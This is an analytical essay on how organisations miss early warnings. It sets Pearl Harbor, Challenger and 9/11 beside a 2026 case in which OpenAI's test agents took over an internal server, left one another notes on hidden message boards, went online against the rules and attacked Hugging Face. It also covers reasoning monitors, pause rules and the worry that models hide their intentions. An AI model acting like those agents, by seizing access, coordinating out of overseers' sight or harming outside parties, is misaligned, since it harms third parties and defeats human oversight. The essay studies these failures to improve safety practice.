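An analyst can explain away a series of signals by finding a harmless cause for each one and forgetting that signal before the next arrives. In the earlier arithmetic, three independent alerts raised the probability of danger from 5% to 77%. An analyst who goes back to 5% after each alert never gets above 17%, so if her threshold for delaying a launch is 20%, she won't delay it however many alerts she receives.

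When evidence is split between teams, as it was between the tester, the engineer and the contractor, nobody has enough of it to worry.

A deviation becomes normal when people see a rule broken without bad consequences and stop treating the violation as a problem. In the interviewer's memo, the engineer's team no longer remarks on the model using other people's logins.

Staff can also misclassify an alarm. If they record the borrowed login as a permissions error, the IT department will close the shared folder, and nobody will ask what the model was trying to do.

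Finally, there is pressure to continue, because a delay has immediate drawbacks while the danger may never materialise. Even honest people can dismiss a warning under this pressure if only those who want to stop have to prove their case.

### An hour at Pearl Harbor

At about 6:45 a.m. on 7 December 1941, the American destroyer Ward attacked a small submarine near the entrance to Pearl Harbor and reported it. The Navy had received many false reports of submarines, so its officers spent the next hour seeking confirmation. Shortly after 7:00, two Army privates at a radar station saw the largest group of aircraft they had ever seen on their screen. They telephoned Lieutenant Kermit Tyler, who knew that American bombers were due from California, and he told them not to worry about it. Japanese aircraft struck just before 8:00.

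Tyler's explanation was good, since the bombers were real and were approaching from nearly the same direction. But he had not heard about the submarine, because that report was going up through the Navy. Somebody who knew about both would have had more reason to doubt the harmless explanations, but with less than an hour left, could have done little more than get crews to their guns and some fighters into the air.

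On 27 November 1941, ten days before the attack on Pearl Harbor, Washington warned General Walter Short, the Army's commander in Hawaii, that hostile action was possible at any moment. He thought the main danger was sabotage by local residents, so he had his aircraft parked close together where guards could watch them, which made them easy targets from the air. He reported that he had taken measures against sabotage, and nobody in Washington corrected him.

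### The Challenger launch

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets, past the rubber O-rings meant to seal it.

Engineers had designed the joint so that hot gas would never damage the O-rings. After the shuttle's second flight, in 1981, they found that gas had damaged one. They calculated that the ring would still have sealed with a good margin, and accepted the risk. When later flights came back with damaged rings, people compared the damage with what they had already accepted instead of with the original design, which allowed none.

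In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance. She concluded that NASA's managers had largely followed the rules, and that each step had seemed reasonable given the one before. Many people had assumed that the managers knowingly broke safety rules to keep to the schedule.

Safe returns made the damage look less serious than it was. Seven earlier flights had come back with heat damage to the O-rings in joints of this kind. If such damage had a one in ten chance of destroying a shuttle, the chance of all seven returning would still be about 48% (0.9^7). By the rule for zero results discussed earlier under failed tests, seven safe returns are compatible with a failure rate as high as 35%.

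On the evening before the space shuttle Challenger's launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, recommended waiting because freezing weather was forecast. They advised against launching below 53°F, the temperature of the coldest launch so far. NASA managers challenged their evidence, partly because a warm launch had also produced damage. Thiokol's managers then overruled their engineers. Some of the engineers later testified that they had felt they were being asked to prove the launch unsafe, when they were used to having to prove that a launch was safe.

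Nobody at the meeting before the Challenger launch had a chart that included the flights without O-ring damage. The presidential commission that investigated the accident made one, and it showed damage on all four flights launched at 63°F or below, compared with three of about twenty warmer flights. The engineers already had this data, which would have made their case against launching much stronger.

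Vaughan's account of the Challenger launch is unsettling because replacing the managers with more careful ones might not have helped. It may be a little too lenient on them, though, because by the evening before the launch, the engineers who knew the joint best had explicitly objected to the risk the managers had gradually come to accept.

### The summer before 11 September 2001

American intelligence agencies received many reports in the spring and summer of 2001 that al-Qaeda was planning something big. Most of the reports seemed to point to targets abroad, so the agencies responsible for domestic security did little.

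On 10 July 2001, an FBI agent in Phoenix wrote a memo suggesting that Osama bin Laden might be sending people to American flying schools. In mid-August, agents in Minneapolis arrested Zacarias Moussaoui, a student pilot whose behaviour had alarmed his instructors. They wanted to search his belongings, but headquarters thought the evidence linking him to a foreign terrorist group was too weak for a warrant. According to the 9/11 Commission's 2004 report, the headquarters managers named as recipients of the Phoenix memo did not see it until after the attacks of 11 September.

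In late August the FBI also learned that Khalid al-Mihdhar, who would be one of the 11 September hijackers, was in the country. The CIA had already connected him with al-Qaeda. The FBI classed the search for him as an intelligence matter, which, as its staff understood the rules, kept out the criminal investigators who most wanted to help. It assigned the search to one agent, marked it "routine" and allowed 30 days to start.

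Nobody knows whether connecting these facts would have stopped the attacks, though the Commission thought publicity about Moussaoui's arrest might have derailed the plot. But almost any reading of the summer's other reports would have made the search for al-Mihdhar urgent, and the people who set its priority treated it as a routine task unrelated to those reports.

### OpenAI's alerts before the Hugging Face attack

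The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is better documented publicly than most failures of warning in AI. OpenAI's technical report on it, published in August, includes what staff had noticed beforehand. The agents in OpenAI's training runs and tests were supposed to work separately, but they all got software from an internal server called Artifactory and began leaving one another notes there.

| Date | What people had noticed | Who read it | How they classed it |
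|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using the message board, and agents on the internet without permission | An internal team | OpenAI has not explained |
| 27 June | Agents in a hacking test scanning the internal network and using the server as a message board and a stepping stone | On-call responders | Activity that did not require stopping the test |
| 5 July | Signs that somebody had taken administrator-level control of the server | Incident responders and their leaders | A security incident, to be fixed by repairing the server |
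| 19 July | Unusual use of the server's credentials | Security responders | Unexpected model behaviour, at first with no known link to Hugging Face |

In late May, the signs had a fairly innocent explanation. Some tasks were broken because they depended on files the agents could not reach. The first note on the board, on 12 May, was a request for a missing file. An observer could have concluded that a program was looking for a way to complete its task. OpenAI has not said whether the team reported what it saw, or to whom.

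METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) mentions in a footnote that several OpenAI researchers said the models had tended to create improvised message boards since at least May. If the researchers knew this in May, the boards may have become normal to them in Vaughan's sense. But they said this after the attack and may have learned it only during the investigation.

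A cybersecurity monitoring tool raised the 27 June alert after detecting the network scanning. The responders traced it to ExploitGym, a test of whether agents can find and exploit flaws in software. They also recognised that agents were using the server as a message board. They described the activity accurately but advised that the run did not need to stop. They apparently did not know that agents had gained administrator access to the server a day earlier. The agents kept that access for about another week, until their heavy use of the server crashed it late on 4 July.

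On 5 July, responders investigating the crash found an unauthorised user account and other signs of a takeover. They took the server offline that day, revoked the agents' credentials, and blocked the route the agents had used. On 6 July they told the maker of the server software about the flaw. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July.

According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not yet know about the message board or understand why the communication between agents mattered. An internal team had seen the board about six weeks earlier, and the on-call responders eight days earlier. The rebuilt server started without the old messages only as a side effect of the repair. Some of the agents in the new tests ran on a model that OpenAI had trained while the board existed, and by 8 July the agents had made another board.

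The responders treated the takeover as a flaw in a server, and they handled that flaw well. But the model's behaviour was also part of the problem, because it looked for such flaws when it got stuck and shared what it found. OpenAI later acknowledged that agents' behaviour does not always fit its traditional categories of safety and security incidents.

No alert seems to have reached the right people during the attack, which peaked between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI had software that checked its models' reasoning for signs of misconduct, but did not run it on these evaluations. This was a failure to collect warnings rather than a case of dismissing them.

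Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had suffered a break-in. OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a customer, to ask whether any of its data was affected. On 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring tool raised the alert about the server's credentials. Responders began stopping the tests, and on 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after its break-in. The two companies had been investigating the same incident. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, points out that OpenAI had gone about a week without knowing that its agents were responsible.

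### "Could have" and "should have"

OpenAI wrote in the technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In a summary published the same day, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), it wrote that they "should have". The summary's wording goes further because it means that staff, or the procedures they worked under, fell short of a standard, not only that a quicker response was possible. OpenAI also acknowledges in the summary that weaknesses in escalating early warning signs contributed to the incident.

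The difference in wording may only mean that different people drafted the two documents, or that a lawyer read one more closely. The summary's wording fits the facts better, because OpenAI had already forbidden the internet access that its team observed in May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also concluded from the technical report that the company had missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

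Outsiders have not checked this part of OpenAI's account. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI and reviewed about 1,300 records of agents' work. Their review is strong evidence about what the agents did, but it did not cover OpenAI's investigation process or the earlier incidents during training. The reviewers also saw only one record from before the server was rebuilt. In that record, from 26 June, an agent discovers other agents using a message board. This supports OpenAI's account of when the board existed, but does not show which employees knew about it.

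### Pressure to keep testing

Two employees warned OpenAI's executives months before the attack, according to The New York Times' *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*. In emails the newspaper's reporters saw, the employees worried that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that testing had to move as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. The employees said no new security measures followed. An OpenAI spokesman told the newspaper that the company took any security concern seriously and recognised a need to move faster on security.

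The emails matter because they described the kind of gap that later kept the attack from triggering an alert. They do not show that a launch date influenced the on-call staff on 27 June or the leaders who approved the restart. Launch pressure may have affected an earlier decision about how much monitoring a test needed.

Other former employees describe similar priorities. The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years* quotes Will DePue, a researcher who left in April 2026, as writing that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". The article's complaints mostly concern the theft of company secrets, so they are only indirect evidence about the tests. David Robinson, who worked on safety transparency at OpenAI, argued after leaving that the company fixes problems only once they emerge, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee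 says company’s safety culture is broken*. The server repair in July fits his description, but one repair is not enough to show that the company usually works this way.

### The case that some failures are unavoidable

The political scientist Richard Betts would probably have warned against judging OpenAI's staff too quickly. In *Analysis, War, and Decision: Why Intelligence Failures Are Inevitable* (1978), he argued that most famous failures happened because the evidence was ambiguous and busy leaders interpreted it to fit what they already believed, not because information was missing or agencies were badly organised. Reforms could help a little, but each had drawbacks. If a service treats every ambiguous sign as an attack, it will exhaust its troops and people will stop listening to its warnings. If it sends every report to the top, leaders will have more than they can read.

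His argument applies to an AI laboratory too. If an alert like that of 27 June came once a week and each one stopped the tests for a day, the company would lose a seventh of its testing time, mostly to false alarms, and some of the lost tests would be safety tests. OpenAI has published the alerts that turned out to matter, but not how many similar ones led nowhere. Ignoring this alert was careless if there was only one other like it that month, but if there were three hundred, the on-call staff were doing what Tyler did, and ignoring such alerts would usually have been right.

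Hindsight makes the problem worse. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people a short account of a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and asked how likely each of four outcomes had been. People who did not know the result put the chance of a British victory at about 34% on average, while those told that the British had won put it at about 57%. People told that one of the other outcomes had happened also rated that outcome more likely. Knowing the outcome also changed which facts in the account people considered relevant. In a second experiment, he asked people who knew the outcome to answer as if they did not, and they still rated it too likely.

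Anyone who reads the table of OpenAI's alerts already knows the outcome, as Fischhoff's second group did. Somebody chose the table's four rows after the attack. OpenAI's own estimates have a similar weakness. OpenAI believes that its current monitoring of models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. But during its investigation, the company improved its monitoring tools' ability to detect the kinds of behaviour that occurred in this incident. Tools adjusted after an incident will do well at detecting that incident, but may do less well at detecting the next one.

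Betts's argument is strongest where acting on a warning is very disruptive and the evidence cannot be improved. In 1941, keeping Hawaii on full alert for months would have worn out crews and aircraft and stopped most training. OpenAI, by contrast, could pause a test for a day, look at the records, and run it again. Some attacks may inevitably go unforeseen, but it doesn't follow that people must let a suspicious test continue.

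### Which of OpenAI's readings were unreasonable

The fairest way to judge how people read a signal is by the facts they had that day and how hard it would have been to check. The 19 July responders did well by that standard. They stopped the tests before they had any sign of a connection with Hugging Face, and they found the connection within about a day.

Contacting Hugging Face on 17 July was also reasonable for anyone who knew only that a supplier had been broken into, since companies that hear such news normally ask whether they are victims too. It would look worse if the people who made the call knew that OpenAI's agents had recently taken over a server, but OpenAI has not said who made it.

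Nobody should blame the team that saw the message board in May for failing to predict an attack on another company, since models often cheat at their tasks and most of that cheating is harmless. But OpenAI had meant to keep those agents off the internet, and they were on it. That breach deserved a report even if the explanation was innocent, and the team did not need to know what it meant to report it. If the team did report it, the fault lies with whoever received the report.

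The judgement of 27 June is harder to defend. In its favour, ExploitGym is a hacking test, so responders would expect alerts about hacking, much as Tyler expected bombers. They also seem to have lacked a clear rule on when to stop a run, which OpenAI has since promised to provide. But the agents' task was to attack the practice targets, and the responders knew the agents were using the company's own server to get around the network. Under the rule from earlier, if a miss would be ten times as bad as a needless pause, a 9% chance of danger is enough to justify the pause. It is hard to see how anyone who knew those facts could have put the chance much lower.

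The restart on 7 July looks like the worst decision, even given what the leaders did not know. They seem to have understood that agents had taken over the server, since they revoked the agents' credentials and limited the requests agents could send it. The takeover alone was a reason to find out why the agents had done it before launching more. Instead, OpenAI resumed testing two days after discovering the takeover, and METR found that the new experiments involved at least tens of thousands of agents.

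The leaders did not know about the message board, but they could easily have found out, which weakens that excuse. Responders had linked an ExploitGym run to the board eight days before the takeover was discovered, and could have told anyone who asked what earlier alerts from those tests had involved. OpenAI had also preserved the old server's storage, which probably still contained the agents' messages.

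## Methods for keeping early signals in view

On 5 July, OpenAI's incident responders found a server flaw that could explain what they were seeing. They repaired it, and testing resumed two days later. Intelligence agencies have spent decades trying to stop analysts from settling for the first explanation that fits. An AI developer could borrow several of their methods, although the best-known one has done poorly in experiments.

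### Analysis of competing hypotheses

Richards Heuer, a CIA analyst, designed the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) to counter confirmation bias, the habit of looking for evidence that supports a favourite explanation. Such evidence can mislead because it often fits rival explanations just as well. Heuer wanted analysts to compare all the explanations at once and reject those the evidence contradicts.

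Suppose a new checkpoint solves 9 of 12 hard hacking exercises, when the previous one solved 2. An analyst using ACH would work through eight steps:

1. List every plausible explanation, worded so that only one can be the main cause. Here they are real skill, contamination (the model met the solutions in training) and a scoring fault (the grading program accepted attacks that do not work).
2. List the relevant evidence.
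3. Draw a table with the explanations as columns and the evidence as rows. Rate each cell from −2 (very inconsistent) to +2 (very consistent), finishing one row before starting the next.
4. Remove any evidence that does not help to tell the explanations apart.
5. Add up the negative ratings only. The explanation with the least against it is the most likely.
6. Check whether the ranking depends on one or two items that could be wrong.
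7. Report how likely all the explanations are, including the losers.
8. Say what future observations would change the conclusion.

| Evidence | Real skill | Contamination | Scoring fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| The score rose from 2 to 9 out of 12 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Most of the solved exercises have published solutions, and the unsolved ones do not | 0 | +2 | 0 |
| The model solved 3 of 5 exercises that testers wrote last week | +1 | −2 | +1 |
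| Four of the successful attacks worked when a tester ran them by hand | +1 | +1 | −2 |
| The logs show many failed attempts before each success | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| The model failed an easier exercise of the same kind | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Total of the negative ratings | −1 | −3 | −2 |

Real skill ranks as the most likely explanation. The analyst drops the score jump that prompted the analysis at step 4, because all three explanations predict it. The ranking depends heavily on the five new exercises. If the testers adapted them from an old contest, contamination's −2 in that row might become 0, which would put it level with real skill. The analyst should therefore find out where the exercises came from before she orders more tests.

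The table also shows two weaknesses of the method. One is that strong support for an explanation makes no difference, because only negative ratings count. If the analyst had only the first two rows and the last row of evidence on the first day, contamination and a scoring fault would tie at 0, even though the pattern of published solutions clearly favours contamination.

The other weakness is that no step accounts for how common each explanation is. Suppose that of the last ten sudden jumps on this benchmark, eight came from scoring faults, one from contamination and one from real skill. Suppose also that the result on the new exercises had an 80% chance under either real skill or a scoring fault, but 10% under contamination. The result of running the attacks by hand had a 90% chance under either real skill or contamination, but 10% under a scoring fault. Bayes' rule then gives real skill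 about 50%, a scoring fault 44% and contamination 6%. If all three explanations had been equally common, the figures would be 81%, 9% and 10%. An analyst who knew the benchmark's history would have the grading program checked again, but the matrix would give her no reason to.

### What the experiments found

Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) ran the most detailed test, reported in *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*. They randomly assigned 50 British intelligence analysts, with an average of 14 months' experience, to two groups. One group received half a day's training in ACH and was told to use it, while the other could work however it liked. Both had to decide which of four fictional tribes a captive belonged to, given the size of each tribe and 12 facts about him, such as the languages he spoke. By Bayes' rule, the most likely tribe had a 46% chance of being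 his.

| What the analysts did | Trained in ACH | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Considered how well each fact told the tribes apart | 20 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| Checked how far the conclusion depended on assumptions | 15 of 25 | 1 of 25 |
| Used the sizes of the tribes | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Reached a conclusion that matched their own working | 16 of 25 | 16 of 16 |
| Chose the most likely tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |

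The training changed how the analysts worked but didn't make their answers more accurate. It may have led them to ignore the sizes of the tribes, because ACH doesn't include a way to use them. Only 5 of the 25 trained analysts followed the rule of counting only evidence against a hypothesis. Most of the others weighed evidence for and against, which was arguably wiser.

The same analysts gave a probability for each tribe. These should have added up to 100%, but the totals averaged 177% in the trained group and 154% in the untrained one. The trained group's probabilities were slightly further from the correct ones. Both differences could be due to chance. The trained analysts were much better at judging which facts were useful, but this did not make their probabilities more accurate.

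Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, tested ACH with vaguer evidence, to address the possible objection that real intelligence rarely comes with exact percentages. They asked 227 Canadian graduates to judge whether graffiti suspects were gang members or street artists. The evidence was background checks worded in phrases such as "likely" and informants' claims with Admiralty grades. The graduates who used ACH were no more consistent in their judgements than the others, and they tended to treat evidence that favoured neither explanation as if it favoured one.

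*Improving Probability Judgment in Intelligence Analysis* (Karvetski, Mandel and Irwin, 2020) reports an earlier experiment relevant to the problem of counting one alert as three. Users of ACH tended to rate two perfectly correlated pieces of evidence as if they were independent, and did so even more when the researchers made the overlap more obvious. Filling in a table row by row seems to encourage this, because each row looks like a separate fact.

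Martha Whitesmith, who studied intelligence analysis at King's College London, tested the version of ACH that the British government teaches, using a scenario based on the intelligence about Iraq's weapons. Karvetski and Mandel report that it reduced neither confirmation bias nor the effect of the order in which people read the evidence. *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (Cheikes, Brown and colleagues, 2004) reports one of the few favourable results. In an experiment with only 24 participants, ACH reduced confirmation bias in people with no experience of analysis, but not in experienced analysts, who had shown less bias to begin with.

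Analysts may also need ACH less than Heuer thought. Of 62 Dutch military analysts and cadets who had not learned ACH, about two-thirds weighed evidence on both sides, and only a fifth relied on supporting evidence alone. Nearly all those who weighed both sides considered how credible the evidence was. Only three of those who relied on contrary evidence alone did so, but that group had just nine people.

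Still, listing the possible explanations may be the most useful step for an AI developer, and these experiments leave it out. The researchers supplied the list, so the experiments did not test whether ACH helps people think of explanations they would have missed. In July 2026, a column headed "the model does this whenever it gets stuck" might have helped OpenAI's leaders before they restarted the tests, though that is only a guess. Writing a list of explanations takes ten minutes and does not require the rest of the method.

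A developer could therefore use the table to record the evidence and choose the next test, and use odds to work out how likely each explanation is. It might also put the explanations in rows and the evidence in columns, the reverse of Heuer's layout. In an experiment with 161 staff and students at a British university, people relied less on supporting evidence alone when the table was arranged this way.

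### Assumptions, devil's advocates and premortems

In a key-assumptions check, a team lists everything that must be true for its conclusion to hold and asks how it knows each one. Before restarting the tests on 7 July, OpenAI's staff might have written, "The agents will stop looking for ways out once we fix this one." Blanchette and Vaast, two management scholars writing in Down To Earth, suggest similar questions for AI agents: what an agent can reach, what it can change, and how people would learn in time that an assumption no longer holds. They would then ask what each new kind of access would make possible, and what that would make possible in turn. There seems to be little controlled evidence on whether such checks improve conclusions.

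A devil's advocate has the job of arguing against the group's view, whatever she thinks of it. In 2001 the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues found that groups came up with more and better solutions when a member really disagreed than when somebody played the part. Colleagues can discount an argument they know the speaker had to make. A developer would probably do better to find an engineer who already has doubts and ask her to speak first.

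In a premortem, devised by the psychologist Gary Klein, a team imagines that its plan has already failed and each member writes down why. Three weeks before the launch of the hospital model, the staff would suppose that it is December and the model has shut down a hospital. Because everyone is asked for a reason, people can voice doubts without having to oppose the launch. In an experiment published in 1989, people gave more reasons for an event when they had to treat it as certain to have happened. The additional reasons are not necessarily better, and a premortem can make any plan sound doomed. It is most useful for finding possible failures to test, but it is a poor way to judge how likely they are.

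### Correcting and pooling judgements

Simple arithmetic improved the 50 British analysts' accuracy more than their training did. If an analyst gives three explanations probabilities of 60%, 40% and 30%, the total is 130% when it should be 100%. The smallest correction is to subtract 10 points from each, leaving 50%, 30% and 20%. Adjusting the analysts' answers this way cut their average error by 35%. Averaging the adjusted answers of all 50 brought the reduction to 61%, and most of the benefit of averaging came from the first two or three people.

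Much of that benefit came from cancelling out extreme answers, since averaging random numbers reduced the error by a similar amount. But averaging the analysts' answers also ranked the four tribes more accurately, which averaging random numbers did not. Karvetski, Mandel and Irwin found that pooled judgements were more accurate when people made them before using ACH than afterwards.

The largest tests of pooling were forecasting tournaments. *Improving the accuracy of geopolitical risk assessments* describes a programme that ran from 2011 to 2015 under IARPA, the research arm of the American intelligence community. Volunteers gave probabilities for events such as a leader losing office by a certain date, and the organisers scored them when the date came. The usual measure is the Brier score, which squares the difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the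 event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower scores are better. The winning team found that forecasters became more accurate when they had about an hour's training in probability and when they worked in groups. Giving more weight to people with good records also improved the team's results.

Suppose three of a developer's employees give chances of 20%, 40% and 60% that the contractor's break-in will happen again on newer software, and it does. Their Brier scores, where lower is better, are 0.64, 0.36 and 0.16, an average of 0.39. The average of their forecasts, 40%, scores 0.36. An averaged forecast never has a worse Brier score than the average of the individual scores, though the best forecaster may still beat it.

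Pooling can go badly wrong when each person has seen different evidence. In the earlier example, the tester, the engineer and the contractor each had one independent alert, and each would correctly have put the chance of danger at 17%. The average is also 17%, but someone who had all three alerts would have put the chance at 77%. Tournament teams often corrected for excessive caution by moving the pooled forecast away from 50%. Here that would wrongly push 17% towards zero, even though every alert had raised the chance of danger from its initial 5%. The staff should share their evidence first, then write down their judgements separately, and only then average them.

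### How far the findings carry over to AI tests

The disappointing results for ACH probably apply to interpreting AI test results too. *Predicting Serial Position Effects*, a chapter that reviews experiments on how the order of evidence biases judgment, found no compelling reason to think that these biases work differently in intelligence analysis than in other kinds of analysis. The tribe exercise also resembled interpreting a test result, since it involved a short list of explanations and numerical evidence. Dhami and colleagues expected ACH to do worse on messier problems than on their tidy one.

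Results from forecasting tournaments are less certain to carry over to AI early warning. Tournament forecasters had hundreds of questions with clear answers, so they could learn from their mistakes and the organisers could find out who was good, but nobody may ever learn whether a model that a developer held back was dangerous. Superforecasters have also done worse than specialists at predicting AI benchmark results. Even in intelligence work, the advantage of pooled forecasts over ordinary analysis is hard to measure because written assessments often give no probabilities.

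Developers have an advantage over forecasters of world events because they can set questions they can answer within days. Before rerunning a test, staff could write down the chance that the model will solve at least three of five new exercises, or that an outside team will get the same result. After fifty such questions, the company would know whose judgement to trust about test results, but it would still know little about who is good at estimating real-world harm.

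### Commitments made in advance

Each of these methods leaves people free to decide what a result means after they have seen it, when a launch may be days away. A developer can remove some of that freedom by committing in advance to take a specific action if a result passes a set threshold.

In the hospital example, the developer might write in January, "If the model breaks into the practice network even once in 40 attempts, we will move the launch back two weeks, and an outside team will make 400 more attempts." When the contractor reports in June that the model broke in once, the manager may still think it was a fluke, but the contractor doesn't have to convince her otherwise, only show that it happened. To launch on time, she would have to change the rule in front of people who remember why they agreed to it.

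People need to be able to tell when a model has crossed the line. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines* (2026) asked whether the models that attacked Hugging Face had reached OpenAI's critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI's definition of that level refers to finding unknown flaws "of all severity levels", and an expert told Fortune it was unclear whether the flaws in this case would qualify. OpenAI did not answer the question directly and said it was conducting a review.

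People can follow a rule with precise numbers and still defeat its purpose. A manager could order 39 attempts instead of 40, or declare the successful run invalid because the contractor used the wrong software version. The rule should therefore specify who runs the attempts and who decides which ones count.

A company can also rewrite the commitment. Anthropic's 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy promised to pause if its models' abilities got ahead of its safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful ones would set the pace, and the world could end up less safe. The new policy relies more on publishing plans for safety work and regular risk reports.

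The argument about competitors is serious, since a pause by one company does little good if a rival with weaker safeguards releases a similar model a month later. But Anthropic had competitors in 2023 too, and a promise to pause is most useful when it is hard to keep. The exception is also very wide, because only one company at a time can have a significant lead over all the others. If every developer adopted the same condition, at most one would have to pause. The risk reports are a gain, since METR could find the flaws in Anthropic's reasoning only because the company had written it down. They help people notice a danger but do not oblige anyone to stop.

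OpenAI is also revising its commitments. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that on 18 August the company said it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. Eleven days earlier, it had said that Astra might have reached the critical level for cybersecurity. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that most of the document dates from December 2023 and that OpenAI thought it no longer fitted the systems it was building. That explanation is plausible, and the new version may be stricter, but the timing is awkward because the company is changing its rules just as its models reach the levels those rules describe.

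Developers need to be able to correct bad rules, so revisions should not be banned. But developers could agree to apply a revised rule only to models they have not yet begun to assess. They could also publish what the old rule would have required for the latest model, so that a company that had loosened its policy to release a particular model would have to disclose it.

### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

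After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI made a much narrower commitment. Its technical report says that automated monitors will examine models' reasoning and actions, and that OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. The most severe alerts, such as those about a breach of a critical security boundary, go to staff on call at any hour. If the safety, security and research teams "cannot conclusively determine within 30 minutes" that such an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes the rule more strongly, as calling for an immediate pause.

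The new rule reverses the burden of proof by requiring a test to stop unless somebody can show that the alert is false. On 27 June, the tests continued because the staff on call saw no need to stop them. Before the Challenger launch, a similar rule would have required the managers to prove that the joint was safe.

A team that continues only when it is 95% sure that an alert is false will pause at a 5% chance of danger. That makes sense if missing a real danger is at least 19 times as bad as pausing needlessly, or 99 times as bad if "conclusively" means 99% sure. Those ratios seem reasonable for a severe alert, since a pause of a few hours does little harm, whereas the July agents broke into another company.

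It is less clear whether the rule would have stopped the tests on 27 June. That alert came from a tool that watches network traffic, and the rule covers severe alerts from the monitors that examine models' reasoning and actions. While investigating, the responders also traced the activity to a known hacking test, and a tired person might have called that a false alarm, even though knowing which test caused an alert doesn't make it false. OpenAI plans to list the behaviours that staff must escalate, including unauthorised coordination between agents, and to settle who can pause a test and who can approve its restart. These details may matter more than the 30 minutes.

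The rule can delay training even when it works as intended. Suppose a large training run sets off five severe alerts a week, all of them false, and the staff clear three in time. If the other two each lead to a six-hour pause, the run loses 12 hours, or about 7% of the week. The monitoring also takes substantial computing power. The Next Web reports that OpenAI's new classifiers, which check the model's internal activity at every token, or fragment of text, add roughly 20% to the computing needed. OpenAI now requires them for its most capable training runs.

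Under pressure to continue, staff who cannot ignore a severe alert may still call it false too quickly or argue for a narrower definition of "severe". To counter this, someone outside the team could review a sample of the cleared alerts each month. Another remedy is automatic shutdown when nobody responds, which OpenAI says it is developing.

So far, the evidence for the rule comes from OpenAI. The company has not published how many severe alerts it receives, how many its staff clear within 30 minutes or how often they have paused a run. The monitors also rely partly on a model's written reasoning, and Fortune cites research, some of it by Anthropic, showing that this reasoning does not always accurately describe what the model is doing. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, told reporters that the company had designed its training to make models less likely to learn to hide their intentions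 in their reasoning.

### Protected dissent

Monitors will not catch everything, and the first person to notice a problem may be a junior engineer with no authority to stop anything. Blanchette and Vaast write that somebody has to carry an unwelcome scenario "into a room where it will delay a release". OpenAI employees did this when they warned executives about weak monitoring, and they were told that testing had to move quickly.

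Since 1971, American diplomats have been able to send disagreements with policy through the State Department's Dissent Channel. Senior officials must reply, and the department's rules forbid retaliation. A similar channel at an AI developer could send objections to a board member as well as to the executives, and require a written answer before launch. Executives could still reject an objection, but they would have to sign their reasons, which a later investigator could read.

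California's SB 53 partly addresses this by protecting certain employees who report catastrophic risks and requiring large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. But an engineer who has seen a model use a colleague's login may not think of it as a catastrophic risk, and a whistleblower system can seem excessive for such a small incident.

### Near-miss reports

Aviation has a system for small observations of this kind. On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

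The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began collecting reports of near misses in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA, which has no power to punish them, took over the following year. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can report anything that worried them, and NASA's staff remove the names, look for patterns and send out alerts. The FAA does not use the reports against the people who sent them, and it generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days. This protection does not cover accidents or crimes.

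An AI version of aviation's reporting system would have been useful to the team at OpenAI that saw agents using a message board in late May, weeks before the attack. A short report to a neutral body could have reached other developers whose agents shared a server, and the proposed weekly council could have reviewed it. Aviation's experience also supports Pistillo and Stix's preference for sending reports to scientific institutes instead of a regulator. Compulsory reports of serious incidents could still go to the regulator, as they do in aviation.

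Anonymity would be harder to protect for AI employees than for pilots. NASA can hide one pilot among tens of thousands of reports a year, while a report about a thousand agents attacking a software server could have come from only a handful of companies. The neutral body might have to withhold some details or delay its alerts, which would shorten the lead time. AI employees also have less personal reason to report than pilots, who would be on board if the next near miss became a crash. Many own shares that could lose value if a report delays a launch, so protection from punishment may not be enough to get them to report.
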